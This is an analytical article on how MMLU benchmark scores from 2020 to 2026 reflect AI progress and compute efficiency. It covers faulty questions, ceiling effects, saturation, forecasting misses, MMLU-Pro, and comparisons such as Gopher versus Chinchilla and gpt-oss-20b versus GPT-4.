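logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is zero at 50% and has no upper limit. Going from 50% to 55% raises it by 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.75.

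The logit suits the study of compute because test scores often follow an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. If the curve is logistic, the logit rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. In the earlier example, a model scores 40%, then 75% with ten times the effective compute and 90% with a hundred times. The two tenfold steps add 35 and 15 points, but a much more even 1.5 and 1.1 in logits. The curve may not be logistic, though, and the conversion magnifies errors near the top. If a change in prompting raises the score by five points, the gain in logits is almost four times as large from 90% to 95% as from 50% to 55%.

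It makes sense to correct MMLU scores for guessing before taking the logit, which gives ln((score − 25) / (100 − score)), with the score in per cent. This formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%.

### Faulty questions and an uncertain ceiling

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked that assumption by having 14 experts review 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. Weighting the subjects by size, they estimate that 6.49% of the test's questions contain errors. Because they reviewed only 100 questions even in the largest subjects, the estimate could be off by about a point either way. The errors are of several kinds:

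| Error | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions reviewed. The answer key was wrong for 33%. But virology has only 166 questions, and professional law adds more faulty questions to the total. If the 18% error rate the reviewers found in law holds for the whole subject, it contains about 280 faulty questions, or 30% of all the faulty questions in the test. Many faulty questions have more than one defensible answer, and the law questions often omit the jurisdiction that applies.

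Gema and colleagues argue that such errors change the ranking of models. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all questions and shared first place on the sound ones. This evidence is thin, because only 43 of the reviewed virology questions were sound, and one correct answer separates first place from fifth. Another reported reversal can't result from removing bad questions. GPT-4 supposedly got about 12 of the 131 human sexuality questions wrong (a score of 91%), but 47 of the 83 sound questions among them wrong (a score of 43%).

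A model can score above 93.5% even if 6.5% of the questions are faulty, because it can still earn points on some of those. A good model may work out what an unclear question means, and if two options are correct, it has an even chance of choosing the one in the key. Suppose a model with perfect knowledge gets half of the questions with two correct options, a quarter of those with none, and no question whose key is wrong. It would score about 95% if it only guessed at the unclear questions and about 97% if it understood them all.

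A model could even reach 100% by matching the wrong answers in the key, either because it makes the same mistakes or because it saw the test in training. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and suggest memorisation as a possible reason. But most of the faulty questions in those subjects have several correct options, so a model could match the key fairly often without memorising anything.

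The ceiling therefore lies somewhere above 93.5%, and exactly where depends on the model. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan et al., 2026) reports that leading models now score above 90%, which makes the ceiling matter more. With a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 86.4% to 90% adds 0.36 to the logit after the correction for guessing. If the ceiling were 93.5%, the same rise would add 0.76, about twice as much. The ceiling makes little difference at lower scores, where a rise from 35% to 43.9% adds 0.78 with a ceiling of 100% and 0.80 with a ceiling of 93.5%.

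## What MMLU scores from 2020 to 2026 show about the pace of progress

The best published MMLU score rose from below 50% in 2020 to about 93% in 2025, and most of that rise came before April 2023. The table gives the best-known scores from this period. Hendrycks and colleagues measured GPT-3's score, and the models' developers reported the others. An asterisk marks a score that is not directly comparable with the others because it comes from a different procedure than the original five-shot test.

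| Model | Date | MMLU score | How the developer tested it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 43.9% | Five-shot | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 60.0% | Five-shot | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 67.5% | Five-shot | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Flan-PaLM | October 2022 | 75.2%* | Five-shot, vote over several chains of reasoning | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | Five-shot | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
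| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 90.0%* | 32 chains of reasoning with a fallback rule | not disclosed |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 88.7%* | No examples, reasoning before the answer | not disclosed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 91.8%* | Long reasoning before the answer | not disclosed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 92.5%* | Long reasoning before the answer | about 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

The compute figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI estimates with wide ranges, from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and from 2 to 20 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, but it inferred this from the model's benchmark scores, so using it to study how scores depend on compute would be circular.

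Some of the scores marked with asterisks depend a good deal on how the model was tested. Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on instructions, scored 72.2% when it had to answer directly. Gemini Ultra trailed GPT-4 on the traditional five-shot test. OpenAI reported a score of 87.2% for GPT-4o on the same test, so its best like-for-like score rose by only 0.8 points in the 14 months after GPT-4. The later models reason at length before they answer, which the original procedure doesn't allow.

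GPT-5 did not set a record, because OpenAI had already reported about 93% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. By then developers were losing interest in the exam. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it left the English original out of its results table and instead reported a score of 91.8% on a version translated into 14 languages. For 2026, Phan and colleagues say only that leading models score above 90% on MMLU.

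From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the MMLU score rose 42.5 points in 2.8 years, or about 15 points a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, it rose about 6 points in 2.4 years, or 2.5 points a year. Based on MMLU alone, progress would seem to have slowed to a sixth of its earlier speed.

### Why the scores follow an S

A slightly more capable model mainly gains the questions that were just too hard for its predecessor. Scores on a test therefore rise fastest when models are reaching the difficulty level of most of its questions, and more slowly before and after that. On MMLU the slow start came before 2020, when small models scored about 25% regardless of size. Gopher and Chinchilla came later, when scores were rising quickly.

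The logit from the previous section makes this exact. Let q be the score after the correction for guessing, as a fraction, and suppose that its logit rises by a constant amount r each year. The score then rises by

75 × q × (1 − q) × r

points a year. The product q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5, which corresponds to a raw score of 62.5%, almost exactly where the record stood in early 2022. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4 the logit rose by 0.93 a year. At that rate, a model at 62.5% gains 17 points a year, a model at 90% gains 8, and a model at 97% gains fewer than 3. The same underlying progress shows up as a sprint or a crawl depending on where the models stand.

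This explains part of the slowdown after GPT-4. How much it explains depends on the exam's ceiling, which faulty questions push below 100% by an uncertain amount:

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4, per year | GPT-4 to GPT-5, per year | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 15.2 | 2.5 | 6.0× |
| Logit, ceiling of 100% | 0.93 | 0.29 | 3.2× |
| Logit, ceiling of 95% | 1.06 | 0.55 | 1.9× |
| Logit, ceiling of 93.5% | 1.12 | 0.86 | 1.3× |

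With a ceiling of 93.5%, most of the slowdown disappears. That is an extreme case, since o3 scored only just below that level, but a ceiling of 95% is quite plausible. With that ceiling, GPT-5 would have scored 94.2% if progress had continued after GPT-4 at its earlier pace. It scored about 92.5%. Steady progress and progress at half speed therefore differ by less than two points, and changing the prompt can move a score by more than that.

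### The forecasts of 2021

Forecasters failed to predict the steep part of the curve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley and one of the creators of MMLU, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on four benchmarks. These included MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), his review of the results, the forecasters had to give predictions for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

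The forecasters predicted that the record MMLU score in mid-2022 would be 57%. Chinchilla held the record with 67.5%, far out in the tail of their distribution. They predicted about 13% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. The results on the other two benchmarks, which test image or video recognition, also fell nearer the tails of the forecasts than the middle, but the forecasters had given them a noticeable probability.

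Some of the surprise on MMLU may have come from Hypermind's interface, which one forecaster, commenting on *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), complained had capped how wide a forecast could be. The forecaster saw a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen within their own 90% interval without the cap. But the cap can't explain why the middle of the forecast was ten points too low, and the forecaster thought the MATH result would very likely have been a miss even without it.

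The forecasters missed by ten points, but they were only a little over half a year late, since Gopher passed their predicted 57% in December 2021. On the flatter parts of the curve, the same timing error would have put them off by only two or three points. A forecast of a single test therefore has to get both the underlying pace and the place on the curve right.

The accuracy of such a forecast also depends on when one or two companies publish. DeepMind produced the whole advance from 43.9% to 67.5% in the table. If it had published Chinchilla four months later, the record at the deadline would probably have been Gopher's 60%, and the forecast would have looked fairly accurate. On MATH, Google published the 50.3% result in the last days before the deadline, and forecasters can hardly be expected to predict publication dates to the week.

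Professional researchers seem to have done no better. Steinhardt wrote that he and the experts he spoke to had also underestimated progress, and he suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the paid forecasters. This is an impression, because nobody had recorded such researchers' predictions in advance. In July 2022, after an hour of discussion with his research group, he registered his own forecasts for the following June. The results fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 66th percentile for MMLU and the 41st for MATH. One good year is weak evidence of skill, but it suggests that the earlier underestimates came partly from not looking closely at what was already under way.

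### A broader measure over the same years

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, does not show progress slowing to a sixth of its earlier speed after GPT-4, though a real slowdown should appear on other tests as well as MMLU. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 125.8 points and GPT-5 150.

| Step | Change in MMLU score | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|
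| Gopher to GPT-4 (1.3 years) | +26.4 | +21.8 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 (2.4 years) | +6.1 | +24.2 |

GPT-5 is further above GPT-4 on the index than GPT-4 is above Gopher, but its MMLU gain over GPT-4 is less than a quarter of GPT-4's gain over Gopher. The early index values are rough because few benchmarks connect the older models to the newer ones. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110 and GPT-4's from 115 to 133, so the two rises could differ more than the table suggests. Still, it is hard to explain by noise a 24-point rise on the index from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when MMLU scores rose by 6 points.

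Epoch AI then tested whether the index had risen at a constant rate. It took the 17 models that set a new high between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines to them, joined at the date that gave the best fit, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold and the date from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. Epoch AI did not test a curve that steepens gradually, so the evidence for faster growth is stronger than the evidence for a sudden change in April 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models.

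The scores behind the fit also hardly changed for a year. GPT-4 had 125.8 points on the index in March 2023, and the best model of early April 2024, a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, had 127.3. Part of the later speed-up may be a recovery from that pause. The first year of the MMLU plateau could reflect a real slowdown, because both five-shot MMLU scores and the index barely rose between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, however, the index gained 22 points in 15 months, and MMLU gained about 4.

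A measure with no fixed maximum gives similar results. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, this length is 9 seconds for a GPT-3 model, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. It grew 36-fold from the GPT-3 model to GPT-4 and 26-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a slightly shorter period, doubling about every six months in both. These tasks are mostly programming and similar technical work, and models could be improving faster at those than at answering exam questions. But the flattening of MMLU scores after early 2024 is clearly due to the test itself, and isn't evidence that AI progress in general had slowed.

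### When a benchmark is saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest achievable score. If their scores are close together but well below that maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better kind of model may end. The definition doesn't include human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

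To measure saturation, they take the best and the fifth-best score on a benchmark and divide the gap between them by its standard error. If R is the result, then

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high. On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives R = 0.30 and an index of 0.92.

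The standard error in this formula is much larger than the usual one because a benchmark with n questions is treated as if it had only √n. This keeps a few enormous test sets from dominating the comparison. MMLU's 14,042 questions count as about 118. If five leading models scored between 91% and 93% on MMLU, the index would be 0.72, which is high. With the ordinary standard error, the two-point gap would be six times the standard error and the index would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the ordinary standard error, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them kept their label.

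The larger error is more reasonable than it looks, because at a score of 90% it gives MMLU a margin of about ±5 points, the size of the largest gap Mai and Liang found between a developer's score and their own. But the square root is a convenient choice that nobody derived from measured noise, and the count of saturated benchmarks depends on it.

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro. They chose benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025, then added some widely cited tests and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. Of the 60, 29 had at least high saturation. This count includes some stagnant benchmarks, since the index only measures how closely the models' scores are bunched. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 with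 a leading score of about 79%.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years. That difference alone could be due to chance, but age was also one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the properties together. The other was the number of questions, with larger tests less saturated. This association comes partly from the formula, because more questions make the standard error smaller and the index lower.

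Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of comparable age. Benchmarks with private test data were no less saturated, and neither were those that asked for free answers instead of multiple choice. The result on private data is the weakest, because only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data. The result on experts is better supported, but crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of age from that of authorship.

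One of their examples of a durable, expert-made test was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but models have since come close to a perfect score on its first version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In slides that summarise the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite this first version as a case of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in model design. An expert-written test may last longer, but a few months of fast progress can still bring scores close to the maximum.

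Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is not a defect if the test was sound and the models have mastered what it measures. This is probably close to the truth for MMLU. A model that scores 93% misses mostly the hardest questions and the faulty ones, so the exam worked as a test of textbook knowledge, but it is no longer useful for comparing the newest models.

### MMLU-Pro

In June 2024, Wang and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere released MMLU-Pro to show differences between models that MMLU scores no longer showed. They tested eight models and removed the MMLU questions that most of them could answer, added harder questions from other sources, and raised the number of answer options from four to ten. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and emphasizes reasoning more than the original.

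At first, the new test separated the top models more clearly than the original exam. GPT-4o led with 72.6%, nine points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, compared with about one point on the original. But that top score already left little room for improvement. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached 84.0% in January 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached about 90% in November 2025 in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. The rise from 72.6% to about 90% took 17 months, while scores on the original exam had taken 14 months to rise from Flan-PaLM's 75% to Gemini Ultra's 90%.

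Comparing MMLU with MMLU-Pro gives another check on the supposed slowdown. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the MMLU score rose by about 4 points and the MMLU-Pro score by about 14, to roughly 87%. The companies that ran these tests used different prompts, which could account for a few of the 14 points but hardly for the whole 10-point gap between the two gains. Corrected for guessing, the logit of the best MMLU-Pro score rose by about 0.86 a year from that test's launch to late 2025, close to the 0.93 a year on MMLU between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The near match may be a coincidence, because logits on two different exams are not the same unit, but it does show that the pace looks normal on a test where the best scores can still rise.

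### Two drivers in one score

These scores don't show how much of the progress came from better software and how much from more compute. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, or roughly 26 to 140 times if Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 is right. Its score reflects that increase multiplied by the software progress made in the same 2.8 years. If software improved 3× a year, it contributed a factor of about 21, and effective compute grew about 1,400-fold. If it improved 10× a year, it contributed a factor of more than 600, and effective compute grew about 40,000-fold. Both rates are consistent with the rise in scores from 43.9% to 86.4%.

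By Epoch AI's central estimates, training compute also grew in the second period, but more slowly. GPT-5 took only about three times as much as GPT-4, which works out to growth of about 1.6× a year, compared with 4.5× a year between the first pair of models. This slower growth could explain some of the slowdown on MMLU, and it makes the rise in the ECI more impressive. But the estimate for GPT-5 is so uncertain that the model may have used anywhere from about the same compute as GPT-4 to ten times as much. A cleaner comparison needs models whose compute is known and nearly equal. The only such pair in the table is Gopher and Chinchilla, whose scores differ by 7.5 points.

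## Comparing models trained with similar computing power

Since effective compute is training compute C multiplied by the software gain S, two models trained with the same C differ in effective compute only because of S. Researchers can therefore compare the scores of models trained with nearly equal compute. They can also find models with nearly equal scores, and the ratio of their training compute is the compute-efficiency gain.

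A difference in points still has to be converted into a factor. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this. The method compares the scores of two models with the same training compute C, one trained by the old method and one that has the improvement. The higher score is then used to estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to reach it. The gain is C′/C. Estimating C′ is the hard part, because it requires knowing how scores rose with compute under the old method, and developers rarely train enough models to show that.

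### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's researchers had concluded from more than 400 smaller training runs that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, rather than Gopher's 280 billion. To test this prediction, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives Chinchilla's MMLU score as 67.5% in the abstract and 67.6% in the results, against 60.0% for Gopher. DeepMind tested both models with five examples per prompt, so differences in procedure should matter less here than in most comparisons.

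Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, equally well in two, and worse in college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, tested smaller versions of Gopher too, which makes it possible to estimate C′. All the versions learned from 300 billion tokens:

| Parameters | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| 417 million | 25.7% |
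| 1.4 billion | 27.3% |
| 7.1 billion | 29.5% |
| 280 billion | 60.0% |

Gopher was trained with 39 times as much compute as the 7.1-billion-parameter model, and the logit of its score, corrected for guessing, is 2.6 higher. That is an increase of 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute. Chinchilla's logit is 0.40 higher than Gopher's, the same gain that about 1.8 times the compute would produce at this rate.

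The 1.8× figure is rough because it assumes a straight line between the scores of two models, one of them barely above chance. If the old method's scores stayed near 25% for longer and then rose steeply, as GPT-3's seem to have done, Gopher was on a steeper part of the curve and the gain was less than 1.8×. Still, the figure is not far from the factor of two to four that Ho and colleagues calculated from the newer recipe's effect on loss.

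The compute wasn't exactly equal either. DeepMind's researchers give 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and say that Chinchilla used the same amount. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives slightly lower figures for both, based on somewhat different token counts. With DeepMind's own token counts, 300 billion for Gopher and 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla, the usual formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ and 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Rae and colleagues report 6.31 × 10²³ for Gopher, but that includes recomputation. To save memory, their software discarded intermediate results and calculated them again when needed, which added a third to the work.

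If the formula is right, Chinchilla had 17% more compute than Gopher. The extra compute would account for about two points of its 7.5-point lead and reduce the gain from 1.8× to 1.5×.

DeepMind also changed more than how it split computing power between model size and data. Chinchilla had a newer optimiser, a slightly different tokenizer and a somewhat different mix of texts. Its training software kept a high-precision copy of the parameters, whereas Gopher's stored them only in a 16-bit format, which Rae and colleagues later found had reduced performance somewhat. These are all software changes, so their effects belong in the 7.5-point gain, but not all of that gain can be credited to the new scaling rule. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that they had only two comparable training runs at this scale and none at intermediate sizes.

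The yearly rate implied by this gain is even less certain. DeepMind published its reports on the two models less than four months apart, and a gain of 1.8× in that time would be about 6× a year. But it had trained Gopher in November and December 2020, a year before publishing the Gopher report. The rate is about 1.6× a year if the period runs from the end of that training to Chinchilla's publication.

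Chinchilla also needs only about a quarter of Gopher's compute for each token it processes or generates, because it has a quarter of the parameters. The training figures don't include this gain.

### PaLM with and without instruction training

Google held far more factors constant with PaLM, because it improved a model it had already trained. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 780 billion tokens. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM scored 69.3% on MMLU.

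Google then produced Flan-PaLM by training PaLM further on more than 1,800 language tasks phrased as instructions, some with worked examples and some with step-by-step reasoning. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) puts this extra training at 0.2% of the original training compute, or about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Flan-PaLM's 72.2% for direct answers is the score to compare with PaLM's 69.3%, because its better-known 75.2% includes a gain from voting.

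Similar gains appear in smaller models. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its own model family, includes five-shot MMLU scores for two versions of a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, one of which Google had trained for longer:

| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| PaLM 62B, trained for longer | 62.8% | 66.1% |
| PaLM 540B | 69.3% | 72.2% |

Longer training added 7.7 points to the 62-billion-parameter model, more than instruction training did. Meta's researchers gave LLaMA-65B brief instruction training, following Google's protocol, and raised its score from between 63% and 64% to 68.9%.

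The two sizes of PaLM allow the same kind of estimate as the Gopher family. The larger model was trained on about the same amount of text with 8.7 times the compute, and it scored 14.2 points higher. On the logit scale, instruction training was worth about 2× the compute for the smaller model (the version with the shorter training) and 1.6× for the larger one. These figures are probably too high, because the larger PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. A developer who balanced model size and text better would have reached Flan-PaLM's score with less compute.

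Even so, a 1.6× gain is large for 0.2% more compute. On PaLM, it would be equivalent to another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training, about 300 times the compute used for the instruction training. Some of the gain may only reflect practice with exam-like tasks, which would make it less useful outside the exam.

The gain from instruction training depends on the data and methods used. *The Flan Collection* (2023) compares several sets of instruction data and methods, all applied to the same saved copy of a model. The best choices did 3% to 17% better than earlier public collections on tasks held out of training. Starting from the same copy is the cleanest design, since the earlier training can't explain any difference.

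Tay and colleagues gave PaLM a different kind of extra training. They used another 1.3 billion tokens from its original training mix and had the model fill in missing passages as well as predict what came next. This took 0.16% more compute and raised the MMLU score from 69.3% to 70.7%. By the calculation used for Flan-PaLM, that is a gain of about 1.25×.

The paper itself reports a compute saving of about 2×. With the method applied, a copy of PaLM saved partway through training, at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, matched the finished PaLM's average score on 26 other language tasks. The finished model had used 2.35 times as much compute. The same change was therefore equivalent to 1.25× as much compute on one test and about twice that on others, and both figures are correct.

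The two methods also seem to overlap. Google's model combining them scored 75.4% with reasoning and voting, only 0.2 points more than Flan-PaLM under a similar procedure. Multiplying the two separate gains would have predicted a larger improvement, though a 0.2-point difference could be noise.

### GPT-3's compute and nearly GPT-4's score

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. It took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and scored nearly as high on MMLU as GPT-4.

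OpenAI didn't publish a FLOP count, but its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives enough information to estimate one. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer, or a little over 210,000 hours. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If OpenAI used 30% to 50% of that speed, training the smaller model took between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which is near the middle of this range.

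The two models used this compute very differently. The smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token. At GPT-3's level of compute, the usual formula implies that it trained on about 14 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI says only that it trained on "trillions" of tokens.

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The user can set how long gpt-oss-20b reasons, and it scored 80.4% at low effort, 84.0% at medium and 85.3% at high.

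If 85.3% is close enough to GPT-4's score to count as a tie, gpt-oss-20b matched GPT-4 with about 67 times less compute, since GPT-4 took about 67 times as much as GPT-3. That would be a gain of 2.2× a year over the 5.2 years from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b, or 5.8× a year over the 2.4 years from GPT-4. Anson Ho uses the same example in his newsletter for Epoch AI and estimates 2× to 5× a year, based on the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models.

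The start date matters so much because GPT-4 had better software than GPT-3. The factor of 67 compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-4, so it leaves out the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which a count from 2020 has to include. If that progress was 3× a year, it added a factor of about 21. The total since GPT-3 would then be 67 × 21, or about 1,400×, which is 4× a year over 5.2 years.

The 2.2× figure would be right only if OpenAI had made GPT-4 by scaling up GPT-3 without improving the data or methods. That is very unlikely, so 2.2× is better read as a lower bound.

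The later start date gives a more meaningful rate, but gpt-oss-20b didn't quite match GPT-4, and it had the advantage of reasoning before it answered. A line from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on the logit scale gives a rough correction for the lower scores:

| Treatment of gpt-oss-20b's score | Compute-efficiency gain over GPT-4 | Yearly rate over 2.4 years |
|---|---|---|
| As equal to GPT-4's | 67× | 5.8× |
| 85.3%, high effort | 57× | 5.4× |
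| 80.4%, low effort | 31× | 4.2× |

The correction is probably too small. Part of the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from software, so compute alone would have raised the score more slowly. Each missing point is therefore equivalent to more compute than the line shows.

GPT-4's compute is uncertain too, and across Epoch AI's interval for it the 5.8× becomes anything from 3.9× to 7.8×.

This comparison reflects reasoning during the test as well as training compute. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high adds 4.9 points without any change to the model, and even at low effort it can reason a little, which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not do in the standard five-shot test. But gpt-oss-20b has only 3.6 billion active parameters, so it can process about 48 tokens with the compute GPT-3 needs for one. Several thousand tokens of reasoning may therefore take no more compute than GPT-3 needed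 to read a long prompt and choose a letter.

OpenAI says it taught the model to reason using reinforcement learning similar to what it had used for o3, but it gives the chip-hours in its description of pre-training. If those hours leave out the reinforcement learning, the true training compute was higher and the gain was smaller.

A tie on MMLU doesn't mean the two models are equally capable either. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, which suits this exam. When the questions were professionally translated, its score at high reasoning effort fell to 60.7% in Swahili and 50.1% in Yoruba. OpenAI also found that it lagged on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and attributed this to its small size. A 57× gain on English exam questions could be much smaller for other uses.

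### Smaller models at the same score

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, tracks the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU. It lists PaLM for 2022, with 540 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini for 2024, with 3.8 billion, or 142 times fewer.

That factor overstates the saving in compute, because Phi-3-mini learned from more text. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, over four times as many as PaLM saw:

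| Model | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.5% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 69.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² FLOP | about 69% |

Phi-3-mini took about 33 times less compute to train than PaLM. Each year over two years, parameters fell by a factor of 12 and training compute by a factor of 5.8.

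Starting from PaLM also makes progress look faster, because PaLM was not the smallest model to pass 60% in 2022. Chinchilla had done so about a week earlier with 70 billion parameters. Phi-3-mini scored nearly the same as Chinchilla with 18 times fewer parameters and about 8 times less training compute. That reduction in compute works out to 2.7× a year, less than half the rate obtained by starting from PaLM.

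Even the compute figures may miss some progress. A common rule, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the Chinchilla results, is that about 20 tokens per parameter give the lowest training loss for a fixed amount of compute. Phi-3-mini was trained on almost 900 tokens per parameter. Developers go far beyond 20 to get a small model that is cheap to run, and accept a somewhat worse result for their training compute. Under this rule, Phi-3-mini's compute would go to a model of about 25 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. If Microsoft had trained that model on data of the same quality, it might have scored higher.

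Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned the shrinking of models into a general measure. They call it capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

The paper defines a model's effective parameters as the size a reference model would need to match its benchmark score, estimated from a curve fitted to the sizes and scores of a family of reference models. Density is the number of effective parameters divided by the number of actual parameters, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. According to the version of the paper published in 2025, density among the best open models at each date doubled about every three and a half months, or grew about 11× a year, a trend called the "densing law".

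Parameter counts fell 12× a year from PaLM to Phi-3-mini, which is almost the same rate, and the same objection applies to both. Density leaves out the number of training tokens, so a developer can raise it just by training a small model for longer. That makes the model cheaper to run but uses more training compute, so it isn't a compute-efficiency gain. Density also depends on which parameters one counts in a mixture-of-experts model. For gpt-oss-20b, it would be almost six times higher with active parameters than with all of them. And because the law is based on the best models at each date on a few popular benchmarks, it also reflects whatever developers did to raise those particular scores.

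The densing law is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly models that run on a laptop or phone reach a given score. But 11× a year is probably too high an estimate of how quickly the compute needed for training falls.

### Teachers and the choice of pairs

Small models often get part of their ability from larger ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations improved its scores on a range of benchmarks by the same amount as using ten times the training compute would have. This extra training used only about 2.5% as much compute as the small model's original training. As usual, that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

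Distillation hasn't always worked so well. Rae and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to copy the probabilities that a 7.1-billion-parameter teacher gave for general text. They measured the results in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The student reached 28.6, compared with 29.5 for the same model without a teacher and 21.7 for the teacher, so distillation closed only about a tenth of the gap. One likely reason it worked less well is that training on explanations improves the particular skills a benchmark tests, while Rae and colleagues wanted a student that was better at predicting text of every kind.

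Ho gives Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how much compute synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, can save. Outsiders can't tell how much of gpt-oss-20b's training text came from larger models. If it learned from a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, adding the teacher's compute to its own would eliminate the entire 67× gain. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward one student would be unfair, since a teacher can serve many students and has other users. But a developer without access to such a teacher couldn't have repeated the result with 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

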